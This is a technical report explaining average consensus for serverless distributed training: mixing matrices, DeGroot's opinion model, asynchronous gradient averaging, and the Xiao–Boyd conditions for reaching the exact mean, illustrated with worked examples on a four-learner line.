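# Average consensus: how networked learners compute the exact mean of their models without a server

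## Averaging models without a central server

Average consensus lets the members of a network compute the mean of their separate values using only messages between neighbours. Each member repeatedly replaces its value with a weighted combination of its own and its neighbours' values. If the weights are right, every member ends up with the mean of the starting values. Control engineers studied the procedure for aircraft formations, satellite clusters and groups of mobile robots. Machine-learning researchers now use it to train models, where each member's value is its model's full list of parameters, which can number in the billions.

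A learner is one member of the network, with its own data and copy of the model. It is also called a node, agent, client, worker or replica. A round is one exchange with neighbours followed by one update.

### What the server does, and why one might drop it

The standard way to train one model on scattered data is federated averaging, which relies on a server. As *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (Bourgerie, Girdzijauskas and Fodor, 2026) describes it, the server picks some learners at random and sends them the current model. Each learner trains its copy for several steps on its own data and sends back the new parameters. The server averages these, giving more weight to learners with more data, to get the model for the next round. If three learners with equally large datasets return 4, 5 and 9 for a parameter, its new value is 6. Until this report returns to data sizes, "exact mean"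 refers to the equally weighted average of all learners' starting values.

The usual complaint about a central server is that training stops when the server fails. A hardware fault, a network outage or an attack can halt training or corrupt the shared model, as *Connectivity-Aware Client Selection in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2026) points out. Large networks also strain the server because every model has to pass through it. *Tutorial on dynamic average consensus* (2018) lists communication, memory and delay among the burdens that grow with the network when one member does all the computing. Participants sometimes cannot agree on anyone to run the server, which Bourgerie and colleagues attribute to governance, trust and incentives.

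In medical imaging, researchers have tried averaging models without a server. *Decentralized Gossip Learning and Federated Averaging for Histopathology Image Classification* (2026) compares federated averaging with gossip, a general name for averaging by exchanges with neighbours, often with one randomly chosen partner per round. In one setting, each learner trains on its own tissue images and then averages its model with those of two neighbours, giving each of the three models a weight of one third.

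Privacy is a weaker argument for dropping the server than it may seem, because the raw data stays with the learners in both designs, and model parameters can leak information about that data to whoever receives them, whether a server or a neighbour. Dropping the server also has a drawback, since training speed and model accuracy then depend on which learners are linked, as Bourgerie and colleagues note. Some systems compromise by having learners average with their neighbours inside a cluster and a server combine the clusters' models from time to time.

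### The problem and the update rule

Xiao and Boyd (2004) state the problem compactly in *Fast Linear Iterations for Distributed Averaging*. There are n learners, and learner i starts with a value x_i(0). It can exchange messages only with its neighbours, the learners it shares a link with. Every learner must end up with the mean, (1/n) Σ_i x_i(0).

For example, four learners might be connected in a line, 1–2–3–4, with starting values (12, 0, 0, 0). Learners 1 and 4 must both reach the exact mean, 3, even though they never communicate directly.

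In each round, learner i computes

x_i(t+1) = Σ_j w_ij x_j(t).

Here w_ij is the weight that learner i gives to what it receives from learner j, and w_ii is the weight it gives to its own value. Where there is no link, the weight is zero. Xiao, Boyd and Kim (2007), in *Distributed average consensus with least-mean-square deviation*, write the same rule as

x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + Σ_j w_ij (x_j(t) − x_i(t)),

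which is perhaps easier to picture: each learner moves part of the way towards each neighbour. The two versions agree as long as each learner's weights, including its own, sum to one.

Putting all the values in one column x(t) and all the weights in one table W, the mixing matrix, turns the n updates into a single equation:

x(t+1) = W x(t).

After t rounds, x(t) = Wᵗ x(0). For the line, six of W's sixteen entries must be zero because the pairs 1–3, 1–4 and 2–4 have no link. The designer can choose the other ten.

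For example, two learners start with the values 6 and 0, and in each round each learner replaces its value with 2/3 of its own plus 1/3 of the other's. After one round they hold 4 and 2, and after two rounds 10/3 and 8/3. The gap between them shrinks from 6 to 2 to 2/3, while the mean stays at 3.

Let J be the n-by-n matrix with 1/n in every entry, so that J x replaces every value with the mean. *Distributed Consensus, Optimization, and Learning under Communication Constraints* (Chen, Michelusi and colleagues, 2026) describes synchronous training through a server as the case W = J, in which one round is enough. The line cannot use J because W must have a zero for each pair of learners that aren't connected, and J has no zeros. Its learners instead approach the mean gradually, using weights for which Wᵗ approaches J as the number of rounds t grows. Some choices of W make the learners agree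 on a value other than the mean. That still counts as consensus, but average consensus requires agreement on the exact mean.

So far each learner has held a single number, but the same method works for a model with a billion parameters. The update only multiplies whole models by weights and adds them, so each parameter of the new model depends only on the same parameter of the old models. Averaging the models is therefore a billion separate scalar problems that all use the same W. For example, if the two learners above hold the two-parameter models (6, 9) and (0, 3), one round gives (4, 7) and (2, 5). The first parameters go from 6 and 0 to 4 and 2, just as before, and the same calculation takes the second parameters from 9 and 3 to 7 and 5.

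Chen and colleagues write this as W ⊗ I_d, where d is the number of parameters and ⊗ (the Kronecker product) makes d copies of the table, one per parameter. A bound on the number of rounds that holds for any single starting number therefore holds for a model of any size. Traffic, however, grows with model size. Each link carries one model in each direction per round, so four learners in a line, each with a billion-parameter model at four bytes per parameter, send 24 gigabytes per round.

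Using a single W for all parameters depends on learners sending whole models. *SPICE* (Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues, 2026) trains language models with a form of gossip in which each learner sends only a small selection of its parameters, which may differ between learners. The learners that contribute to an average, and their weights, then vary from parameter to parameter.

### Graphs, eigenvalues and stochastic matrices

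The learners and their links form a graph. A graph is connected if some chain of links joins every pair of learners. Averaging works only on a connected graph. If the link between learners 2 and 3 were cut, none of the 12 would reach learners 3 and 4. A graph is sparse if it has only a small share of the possible links, such as a line of a hundred learners, which has 99 of a possible 4,950. The diameter is the number of links between the two learners that are furthest apart, which is 3 for the line of four. Learner 4 therefore holds 0 until the third round, whatever the weights.

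A learner's degree is its number of neighbours. The graph Laplacian L collects the degrees and the links in one matrix, with the degrees on the diagonal and −1 for each link. For the line of four it looks like this:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| **3** | 0 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| **4** | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Multiplying L by the learners' values gives each learner's total difference from its neighbours. The starting values (12, 0, 0, 0) give (12, −12, 0, 0). Learner 1 is 12 above its neighbour, learner 2 is 12 below one neighbour and level with the other, and the other two learners are still level with their neighbours. If all the values are equal, the result is zero everywhere.

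Most of the theory uses eigenvectors. A (right) eigenvector of W is a non-zero vector v that W only rescales, so that W v = λ v, and the number λ is its eigenvalue. The two-learner matrix with weights 2/3 and 1/3 turns (1, 1) into (1, 1) and (1, −1) into (1/3, −1/3), so its eigenvalues are 1 and 1/3. The starting values (6, 0) are 3 × (1, 1) plus 3 × (1, −1). Each round leaves the first part, the mean, unchanged and divides the second part, the disagreement, by three, which is why the gap went from 6 to 2 to 2/3.

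The Laplacian of the same pair has eigenvalues 0 and 2. A Laplacian always has the eigenvalue 0, with (1, 1, …, 1) as an eigenvector, and in a connected graph 0 occurs only once. The line with its middle link cut has the eigenvalue 0 twice, once for each piece.

A left eigenvector is a vector u that satisfies uᵀW = λuᵀ. When λ = 1, the sum of the learners' values weighted by u stays the same from round to round. Suppose learner 1 now weights the two values 1/2 and 1/2, while learner 2 puts 1/4 on learner 1's value and 3/4 on its own. The left eigenvector for eigenvalue 1 is (1/3, 2/3), so one third of the first value plus two thirds of the second stays constant. From (6, 0) that sum is 2, and the next values, (3, 1.5), give 2 again. The two learners will therefore agree on 2 instead of the mean, 3.

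The spectral radius of a matrix, written ρ, is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. A matrix with eigenvalues 0.5 and −0.8 has spectral radius 0.8. If the spectral radius is below one, repeatedly multiplying any vector by the matrix shrinks it toward zero. W has an eigenvalue of 1 because it preserves the mean, so the contraction factor is defined as ρ(W − J), which leaves out the mean and measures only how quickly disagreement shrinks. For the pair with weights 2/3 and 1/3, the contraction factor is 1/3. The spectral gap is one minus the contraction factor, here 2/3, and a small gap means slow averaging.

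A matrix with non-negative entries is row-stochastic if every row sums to one, which makes each new value a weighted average of the old ones. It is column-stochastic if every column sums to one, which keeps the total over all learners constant. A doubly stochastic matrix has both properties. The table shows one round with each kind of matrix, starting from the values (6, 0).

| Kind | Row 1 of W | Row 2 of W | Values after one round | Total |
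|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row-stochastic | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/4, 3/4 | 3, 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Column-stochastic | 1/2, 1/4 | 1/2, 3/4 | 3, 3 | 6 |
| Doubly stochastic | 2/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 2/3 | 4, 2 | 6 |

The column-stochastic pair seems to have finished after one round, but its values move to 2.25 and 3.75 in the next round because its weights preserve the total without keeping equal values equal.

### Flooding and all-reduce

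Flooding is one of the older and more direct ways to get a mean without a server. Each learner keeps a table of all the starting values it has received and swaps tables with its neighbours in every step. After as many steps as the network's diameter, every learner has all the starting values. Xiao and Boyd note that the learners can then compute any function of the values, so they could find a median as easily as a mean. On the line, flooding takes three steps and gives the exact mean.

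Flooding requires each learner to store every learner's model. A billion-parameter model takes 2 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so with a hundred learners, each needs 200 gigabytes. With averaging, a learner stores and updates only its current value, an advantage that *Efficient Information Aggregation Strategies for Distributed Control and Signal Processing* (2010) stresses. *Controlled Hopwise Averaging* (2010) also calls flooding extremely wasteful of bandwidth and energy, because it carries every individual value across the network when only the mean is needed.

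The storage argument for averaging is stronger than the bandwidth argument, which depends on the graph and on how precise the mean has to be. If learners on the line send only the entries that a neighbour lacks, flooding takes 12 messages, since each of the four values crosses each of the three links once. Averaging takes six messages per round, so it has also used 12 after two rounds, but by then learner 4 has received no information about the value at the other end of the line.

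Data centres use all-reduce, an operation that sums or averages the data held by all the machines and gives every machine the exact result. In the simplest implementation, each machine sends all its data to every other machine. *The Life of a Token* (2026), a tutorial on network traffic in language-model training, gives the total traffic as p(p−1)M bytes for p machines holding M bytes each. In its running example, eight processors each hold 256 megabytes of gradients (the corrections computed in a training step), so each exchange transfers about 14.3 gigabytes.

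Ring all-reduce reduces the total traffic to 2(p−1)M, or about 3.6 gigabytes. Fazel, Burchard and Liebeherr (2026), in *Performance Analysis of Distributed Training with Ring AllReduce*, illustrate it with four workers in a ring, each of which splits its data into four chunks, a, b, c and d. In the first step, worker 1 sends its chunk a to worker 2, worker 2 sends its chunk b to worker 3, and so on. Worker 2 then adds its own chunk a to the one it received and sends the sum to worker 3. After three steps, worker 4 has the complete sum of the a chunks, and each of the other workers has the complete sum of a different chunk. Three more steps pass these sums to every worker, and dividing by four gives the mean. With p workers, the process takes 2(p−1) steps, and each worker sends 2(p−1)/p times the size of its data, which is 1.5 times for four workers and less than 2 for a ring of any size.

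Ring all-reduce needs no server, and learners send messages only to their neighbours. The line of four has no link to close the ring, but it can use a version that works along a tree. Learner 1 sends its 12 to learner 2, which adds its own value and passes the sum on. Learner 4 divides the total by four and sends the mean, 3, back along the line. This gives the exact mean in six messages, as many as a single round of averaging takes.

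The reason to use average consensus instead of all-reduce is that all-reduce requires the participants to agree on an order, and all of them have to be present and keep up. Cagnasso and colleagues point out that each training step with all-reduce waits for the slowest participant. In a model by Fazel and colleagues, where every step takes a random time with an exponential distribution, the share of time that a worker spends idle approaches 50% as the ring grows, even though all the workers are equally fast on average. This model assumes a lot of randomness. If the delays were constant and the network had no bottleneck, the workers could be busy all the time.

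Outside the data centre, participants also leave. *Agora* (2026), a system for training language models over the open internet, uses only machines run by Pluralis, which have fast and reliable connections, to do the averaging. Each of these machines averages its own slice of the model. If one left halfway, its slice would not be averaged, and every participant would use its own local values for that slice. This arrangement keeps the run going, but it makes everyone else depend on a small group of machines again.

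Cagnasso and colleagues expect gossip to avoid bottlenecks, cope with connections of unequal speed and survive the failure of individual links. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) makes a similar case for exchanges with one or two partners, arguing that each step involves fewer links than all-reduce. Lower traffic is a lesser attraction. For 16 replicas of a model with d parameters, Cagnasso and colleagues calculate that each worker sends 1.875d values in ring all-reduce and 2d in gossip with two partners. With one partner, the traffic falls to d values per round. But a round of gossip generally leaves the learners with different models, while all-reduce gives them the exact mean, so a fair comparison has to count how many rounds the learners need, which depends on W.

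## 1974 to 1986: agreement, but on a weighted average

The value that the learners agree on depends on W too, and on the line of four an obvious choice of weights misses the mean. Suppose each learner takes the plain average of its own value and its neighbours' values. Learners 1 and 4 then give weight 1/2 to each of two values, and learners 2 and 3 give weight 1/3 to each of three. Starting from (12, 0, 0, 0), the values change like this:

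| Round | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learner 3 | Learner 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 3.33 | 1.33 | 0 | 2.42 |
| 3 | 4.17 | 3.22 | 1.56 | 0.67 | 2.40 |
| Limit | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The learners come to agree, but on 2.4 instead of 3. The theory that explains both facts began as a model of how people form opinions.

### DeGroot's model of group opinion

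In *Reaching a Consensus* (1974), the American statistician Morris DeGroot considered a group of people with different opinions about an unknown quantity. Each person repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of the group's current opinions. The weights are fixed and express how much each person trusts each of the others. In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (2010), Golub and Jackson mention precursors to this model by John French in 1956 and Frank Harary in 1959.

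DeGroot's rule is x(t+1) = W x(t), where W is row-stochastic. Each row of W must sum to 1, but this doesn't limit how much weight a person receives from everybody else.

The first round of averaging has a good statistical justification. If people start with independent, normally distributed measurements of the same quantity, they should combine the measurements they hear by weighting each one according to its precision. Golub and Jackson explain that this argument no longer holds in the second round, because people then hear the same information again and treat it as new. On the line, learner 2 takes in a third of learner 1's value of 12 in the first round, and learner 1 takes part of it back in the second. This repetition makes the model doubtful as an account of rational belief, but it matters less for machines, which only have to carry out the procedure.

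DeGroot analysed the procedure by treating W as a Markov chain, a process that moves at random between states, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. A walker at learner i moves to learner j with probability w_ij. The entry in row i and column j of Wᵗ is the probability that a walker who starts at i is at j after t steps. Learner i's value after t rounds is the expected starting value at the walker's position after t steps. On the line, a walker who starts at learner 1 is back there after two steps with probability 5/12, and 5/12 of 12 is 5, the value in the table. The walker moves from listener to source, opposite to the flow of information.

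### Why the learners agree

Each new value is a weighted average of old ones, so the highest value in the group can never rise and the lowest never fall. Agreement therefore only requires the gap between them to shrink to zero.

After three rounds on the line, every learner's value depends on every starting value, so W³ has no zeros. Its smallest entry is 1/18, the weight that learners 1 and 4 give to each other's starting values. The learner with the highest value after three rounds therefore gives the lowest starting value a weight of at least 1/18, and the learner with the lowest value gives the highest starting value a weight of at least 1/18. This means the range is at most 1 − 2/18, or 8/9, of what it was at the start. The same argument applies to every later set of three rounds, so the range goes to zero. The bound is very loose, since the range in the table falls from 12 to 3.5 in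 three rounds.

The argument works whenever some power of W has no zeros. Agaev and Chebotarev (2011), in *The Projection Method for Reaching Consensus and the Regularized Power Limit*, report that DeGroot found a weaker condition sufficient, in which some power of W has at least one column without zeros. This means that at least one person's starting opinion has reached everyone at the same time.

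For a power of W to have no zeros, the graph must be strongly connected and aperiodic. A graph is strongly connected if information can travel from any learner to any other along links that may run in only one direction. A cycle is a route along the links that returns to its starting point, and a graph is aperiodic if no whole number greater than one divides the lengths of all its cycles. A learner that gives weight to its own value has a cycle of length one, so one such learner makes a strongly connected graph aperiodic.

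Without aperiodicity, opinions can cycle forever. Wolitzky (2022) gives an example in *The DeGroot Learning Model*, a set of MIT lecture slides. One person listens equally to two others, who both listen only to the first. Opinions of (1, 0, 0) become (0, 1, 1), then return to (1, 0, 0). The same problem arises on the line of four if the learners average only their neighbours' values. From (12, 0, 0, 0), they end up alternating between values close to (4, 0, 4, 0) and (0, 4, 0, 4).

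Without strong connection, separate groups may settle on different values. Agaev and Chebotarev give an example with seven people, in which a group of three and a group of two each listen only to their own members and reach their own consensus. The other two people listen to both groups and to each other, but never agree with anyone. One ends up with a mix of about 73% of the first group's opinion and 27% of the second's, and the other with 36% and 64%. These two people's starting opinions have no lasting effect.

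Learners can reach agreement without being strongly connected. If just one group listens only to itself, that group is aperiodic, and everyone else listens to it directly or indirectly, then everyone adopts the group's consensus. This does not help with averaging models, because the learners outside the group contribute nothing to the result.

The Perron–Frobenius theorem, a classical result about matrices with non-negative entries, implies that if some power of a row-stochastic W has no zeros, then W has the eigenvalue 1 only once and its other eigenvalues all have absolute value below 1. For plain averaging on the line, the eigenvalues are 1, 0.73, 0.17 and −0.23. As with the pair of learners earlier, the part of the values with eigenvalue 1 never changes, while the other three parts shrink, and the slowest is multiplied by about 0.73 each round. The two kinds of failure occur when W has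 extra eigenvalues of absolute value 1. The matrix for two learners that keep swapping values also has the eigenvalue −1, and the matrix for two learners that ignore each other has the eigenvalue 1 twice.

### Where they agree

If everyone ends up with the same value whatever the starting values, all the rows of Wᵗ must approach the same row of weights, π = (π_1, …, π_n). The common value is then

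Σ_i π_i x_i(0).

Golub and Jackson find π with a short argument. A group that starts from x(0) holds W x(0) one round later. A second group that starts from W x(0) simply runs one round ahead of the first, so both must reach the same limit. Hence πᵀx(0) = πᵀW x(0) for every possible x(0), which is only possible if

πᵀ = πᵀW.

So π is the left eigenvector of W for eigenvalue 1, scaled so that its entries sum to one. In the Markov chain, π_i is the long-run share of time the walker spends at learner i.

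For one learner, the equation is π_i = Σ_j w_ji π_j. A learner has a lot of influence if influential learners give it a lot of weight, and the weight it gives itself counts too. In Wolitzky's main example, the first person gives equal weight to all three opinions, the second averages their own opinion with the first's, and the third keeps three quarters of their own opinion and takes one quarter from the second. Their influences are 3/11, 4/11 and 4/11. The third person has more influence than the first, even though only the first listens to them, because the third changes their mind slowly.

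### Plain averaging favours well-connected learners

For plain averaging there is a simple formula for π. Let d_i be learner i's degree, so that it gives weight 1/(d_i + 1) to its own value and to each neighbour's. Suppose that π_i = c(d_i + 1) for some constant c. The contribution of learner j to the right-hand side of the equation for π_i is then

w_ji π_j = c(d_j + 1)/(d_j + 1) = c

if j is i itself or one of its neighbours, and zero otherwise. There are d_i + 1 such contributions, so they add up to c(d_i + 1), which is π_i as required. Each learner's influence is therefore proportional to its degree plus one. Golub and Jackson give the version in which people ignore their own opinions, where influence is proportional to the degree alone, and credit it to a 2003 paper by DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel.

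On the line, the degrees plus one are 2, 3, 3 and 2, so π = (0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2). The learners agree on 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 if the 12 starts at learner 1 and on 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 if it starts at learner 2, although the exact mean is 3 in both cases.

A star, in which one hub has a link to every other learner and there are no other links, is much worse. The hub's degree plus one is n, and each of the other n − 1 learners has 2. The hub's influence is

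n/(n + 2(n − 1)) = n/(3n − 2),

which is close to a third however many learners there are. In a star of 100, the hub has 33.6% of the influence and each other learner about 0.7%, when an equal share would be 1%. In a ring, by contrast, every learner has two neighbours, so plain averaging gives the exact mean.

How much this matters depends on what the values represent. In Golub and Jackson's setting, everyone starts with an independent, noisy estimate of the same true quantity. Any weighted average is then unbiased, and the weights affect only how much noise is left. If the estimates have equal variance, the variance of the result is Σ_i π_i² times that of a single estimate. This factor is 0.26 for the line, against 0.25 for the exact mean, so the unequal weights add almost no noise. For the star of 100 it is about 0.117 instead of 0.01. Golub and Jackson prove that a growing group's consensus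 approaches the truth if and only if the largest influence of any one member shrinks to zero. A growing line meets this condition, but a growing star does not, because the hub's error never averages out.

Learners with different kinds of data are not all estimating the same quantity. If one hospital's scans come from a different type of scanner, the result depends on how many links that hospital has, and on a line this dependence does not average out as it does with pure noise. Equal influence requires the columns of W to sum to one as well as the rows, a condition that control theorists examined in 2003 and 2004. (Unequal data sizes can tilt the result in a similar way.)

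### Delays, unsynchronised updates and gradient steps

In DeGroot's model everyone updates at the same moment, using everyone else's latest value. In the early 1980s, John Tsitsiklis, Dimitri Bertsekas and Michael Athans at MIT studied what happens when processors cannot do this. Tsitsiklis and Athans (1983), in *Distributed Optimization Algorithms with Communications*, argue that synchronised algorithms need a great many messages and must wait for the slowest connection. They also wanted to model human organisations, whose members are less synchronised.

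Bertsekas, Tsitsiklis and Athans (1984), in *Convergence Theories of Distributed Iterative Processes*, describe a scheme much like today's decentralised training. Every processor holds a complete copy of the solution. When it receives another processor's copy, it replaces its own with a weighted average of the two. At other times it takes a gradient step, a small change to its copy in the direction that most quickly reduces a cost function. They point out that this could be wasteful if the gradients are exact, because the processors would nearly duplicate each other's work, but that if the gradients are noisy, combining the copies averages out some of the noise.

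Tsitsiklis, Bertsekas and Athans (1986), in *Distributed Asynchronous Deterministic and Stochastic Gradient Optimization Algorithms*, analyse a general version. Leaving aside the option of sending only parts of the solution, the update is

x_i(t+1) = Σ_j w_ij(t) x_j(τ_ij(t)) + γ s_i(t).

Here τ_ij(t) is when learner j sent the value that learner i uses at time t, which may be well before t. The gradient step is s_i(t), and γ is the step size. The weights can change from round to round but stay row-stochastic.

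Without gradient steps, this is DeGroot's model with delays and changing weights. *Convergence in Multiagent Coordination, Consensus, and Flocking* (Blondel, Hendrickx and colleagues, 2005) gives conditions that guarantee the learners will agree. Each learner must always give at least some minimum weight to its own latest value and to any value it uses from a neighbour. Messages must keep linking all the learners, directly or indirectly. Message delays must be bounded, and so must the time between messages on any link that remains in use.

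*Problems in decentralized decision making and computation* (Tsitsiklis, 1985) gives the full proof, which again follows the shrinking range. An old value may still be in transit, so the range now has to cover the values from the last B rounds, where B is the limit on delays. Over a long enough period, every learner influences every other, and this range shrinks by at least a constant factor.

The limit on delays is necessary. Blondel and colleagues describe two learners that start at 0 and 1 and repeatedly average their current value with an old copy of the other's. If they use the same old copies for long enough, they nearly swap values. If they wait even longer each time before exchanging new copies, they can keep swapping forever without agreeing.

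Under these conditions the learners are certain to reach a common value, but it depends on the weights and the timing of the updates, so it may not be the mean. Suppose two learners start at 6 and 0 and both use weights of 1/2. If they update together, both reach 3 in one round. If they take turns and learner 1 goes first, learner 1 moves to 3, learner 2 to 1.5, learner 1 to 2.25, and so on, until they agree on 2. If learner 2 goes first, they agree on 4. Even a doubly stochastic table of weights does not guarantee the mean when learners update at different times.

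Gradient steps keep changing the value that the learners would agree on. To handle this, Tsitsiklis and colleagues define y(t) as the value that all the processors would eventually reach if they stopped taking gradient steps at time t but continued to average. Nobody can calculate y(t) at the time, because it depends on future messages, but it follows a simple rule:

y(t+1) = y(t) + γ Σ_i φ_i(t) s_i(t).

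The weights φ_i(t) play the same role as π_i. They can be unequal, but for every processor that takes gradient steps they stay above some fixed positive number. Each copy's distance from y(t) is roughly proportional to the step size and to the sum of the longest delay and the longest gap between messages. With a small enough step size, the processors therefore behave almost like a single processor doing gradient descent. Tsitsiklis and colleagues prove that the differences between the copies go to zero and, under some further assumptions, that the gradient does too. Their result covers gradients whose noise fades as the solution improves. If the noise persists, the step size has to shrink over time, and the gaps between messages are then allowed to grow.

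The unequal weights did no harm in their setting because all the processors were minimising the same cost function. A step that reduces the cost for one processor reduces it for all of them, so any positive weights will work. In decentralised training, each learner usually has its own cost function f_i, which measures the error on its own data. With a fixed W and small steps, the learners move towards the minimum of Σ_i π_i f_i instead of that of the equally weighted average. Suppose the learner at one end of the four-learner line has the cost function (x − 12)²/2 and the other three have x²/2. The average cost is lowest at x = 3, but with plain averaging and small steps the learners end up near 2.4, however long they train.

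## 2003 to 2004: the conditions for reaching the exact mean

Agreement on 2.4 is a failure only if the task requires the mean. Robots that need to move in the same direction can settle on any common heading. Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2006), in *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, note that Jadbabaie, Lin and Morse used plain averaging in their analysis of flocking. Sensors that pool their measurements and learners with different kinds of data usually need the mean itself.

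In the spring of 2003, two pairs of researchers submitted papers on the conditions for reaching the mean. Xiao and Boyd studied networks that update in rounds, while Olfati-Saber and Murray (2004), in *Consensus problems in networks of agents with switching topology and time-delays*, studied networks whose values change continuously.

### Three conditions on W

Xiao and Boyd prove that Wᵗ approaches J, so that the learners reach the exact mean from any starting values, if and only if W meets three conditions.

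| Condition | Requirement | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Column condition | Every column of W sums to one | Each round keeps the total of the values, and therefore the mean |
| Row condition | Every row of W sums to one | Learners that already agree stay where they are |
| Spectral condition | ρ(W − J) < 1 | Disagreement dies out |

Learner i's column holds the weights that every learner, including i, gives to i's value. If the column sums to 5/6, for example, the total loses a sixth of i's value in each round.

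On the line of four, the learners can meet all three conditions by giving weight 1/3 to each neighbour and the rest to their own value:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| **3** | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **4** | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The only change from plain averaging is that learners 1 and 4 keep 2/3 of their own value instead of 1/2. The mean now stays at 3. The last column below gives the root mean square distance of the four values from the mean.

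| Round | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learner 3 | Learner 4 | Mean | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5.20 |
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3.32 |
| 2 | 6.67 | 4 | 1.33 | 0 | 3 | 2.56 |
| 3 | 5.78 | 4 | 1.78 | 0.44 | 3 | 2.05 |
| Limit | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

This W has eigenvalues 1, 0.80, 0.33 and −0.14, so its contraction factor is 0.80. Plain averaging is slightly faster, with a factor of 0.73, but the learners converge to the wrong value.

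### Why the conditions are enough

After t rounds, the learners' differences from the exact mean are (Wᵗ − J) x(0), so the proof has to show that Wᵗ − J shrinks to zero. It rests on the identity

(W − J)ᵗ = Wᵗ − J,

which follows from three facts about J:

- WJ = J. Each column of J contains n equal values, and the row condition means that W leaves equal values unchanged.
- JW = J. Each entry of JW is 1/n times a column sum of W, and the column condition makes that sum one.
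- J² = J. Replacing every value with the mean a second time changes nothing.

For two rounds, multiplying out gives

(W − J)² = W² − WJ − JW + J² = W² − J − J + J = W² − J.

The same step works from any round to the next. If the identity holds for t rounds, then

(W − J)ᵗ⁺¹ = (Wᵗ − J)(W − J) = Wᵗ⁺¹ − WᵗJ − JW + J² = Wᵗ⁺¹ − J,

because WᵗJ is also J. The identity therefore holds for every t. Under the spectral condition, the powers of W − J shrink to zero, so Wᵗ approaches J.

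The pair of learners with weights 2/3 and 1/3 illustrates the identity. W − J has entries 1/6 and −1/6, and its square has entries 1/18 and −1/18. W² has entries 5/9 and 4/9, and subtracting 1/2 from each also gives 1/18 and −1/18.

### Why W must meet all three

For the other direction, if Wᵗ approaches J, then so does Wᵗ⁺¹. But Wᵗ⁺¹ equals W times Wᵗ, so it also approaches WJ. Hence WJ = J, so every row of W sums to one. Similarly, writing Wᵗ⁺¹ as Wᵗ times W gives JW = J, so every column sums to one.

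Under both conditions, the identity (W − J)ᵗ = Wᵗ − J holds again, and both sides must go to zero. If W − J had an eigenvalue λ of absolute value 1 or more, each round would multiply its eigenvector by λ, and the result would never shrink to zero. So ρ(W − J) must be below 1.

Xiao and Boyd take a longer route, which also explains why the eigenvalue 1 can occur only once. They use the fact that Wᵗ has a limit if and only if W has the form

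W = T [ I_κ 0 ; 0 Z ] T⁻¹,

where the semicolon separates the two rows of blocks, I_κ is an identity matrix of size κ, and Z has a spectral radius below 1. In suitable coordinates, then, W leaves κ directions unchanged and shrinks all the others to zero. The limit of Wᵗ has rank κ, which means that its outputs fill a space of κ dimensions. All the outputs of J are multiples of (1, 1, …, 1), so J has rank 1 and κ must be 1. Comparing the limit with J then shows that the left and right eigenvectors for eigenvalue 1 are both multiples of (1, 1, …, 1), which gives the column and row conditions.

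### Why the condition concerns W − J

The spectral condition differs from ρ(W) < 1, which would send every model to zero. Suppose two learners each give a weight of 0.6 to their own value and 0.3 to the other's. The eigenvalues of W are 0.9 and 0.3, so ρ(W) is below 1. Starting from (6, 0), the learners move to (3.6, 1.8) and then to (2.7, 2.16). Their values converge, but the total falls by 10% each round and is about 0.03 after 50 rounds. If these were neural networks, every parameter would be close to zero and the models would be useless.

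The row condition rules out ρ(W) < 1 because it gives W the eigenvalue 1. Subtracting J changes this eigenvalue to 0 and leaves the others unchanged. W and J both map the vector (1, 1, …, 1) to itself, so W − J maps it to zero. If v is an eigenvector of W with an eigenvalue λ other than 1, the column condition means that Wv has the same total as v. But Wv is also λv, whose total is λ times as large. The total must therefore be zero, so Jv = 0 and (W − J)v = λv. On the line, the eigenvalues of W − J are 0, 0.80, 0.33 and −0.14.

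Every row-stochastic matrix W has spectral radius ρ(W) = 1, including those with which the learners never agree, so requiring ρ(W) = 1 is not enough either.

### Breaking the column condition

Plain averaging on the line meets the row and spectral conditions, but the columns of its weight matrix sum to 5/6, 7/6, 7/6 and 5/6. The total therefore falls to 10 in the first round if the 12 starts at learner 1, and rises to 14 if it starts at learner 2.

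A faulty learner can have a more serious effect. In the lecture notes *Introduction to Graph Theory and Consensus*, Murray (2009) considers a member that gets stuck and keeps sending the same value. Suppose this happens to learner 4 on the line, using the weights that normally give the exact mean. Its row becomes (0, 0, 0, 1), which still sums to one, but column 3 now sums to 2/3 and column 4 to 4/3. The other learners keep moving towards learner 4's value, which nothing they send can change, so all four end up at 0 and the 12 has no effect on the result. Checking that the models agree would not reveal the fault, because they do agree.

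### Breaking the row condition

Suppose each learner on the line divides its value equally among itself and its neighbours, then adds up the shares it receives. This swaps the rows and columns of the table for plain averaging, so the columns sum to one but the rows do not. If the learners all start at the exact mean, 3, they do not stay there. Learner 1 keeps 1.5 and receives 1 from learner 2, for a total of 2.5. Learner 2 keeps 1 and receives 1.5 from learner 1 and 1 from learner 3, for a total of 3.5.

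The values approach (2.4, 3.6, 3.6, 2.4). Their total is still 12, but the middle learners hold more because they receive more shares. Push-sum, a method for one-way links, corrects such differences by dividing one running sum by another.

### Breaking the spectral condition

A doubly stochastic W meets the row and column conditions but can still fail to remove disagreement. Chen and colleagues give the example of two learners that swap values every round. The swap matrix has an eigenvalue of −1, which remains after subtracting J, so ρ(W − J) = 1.

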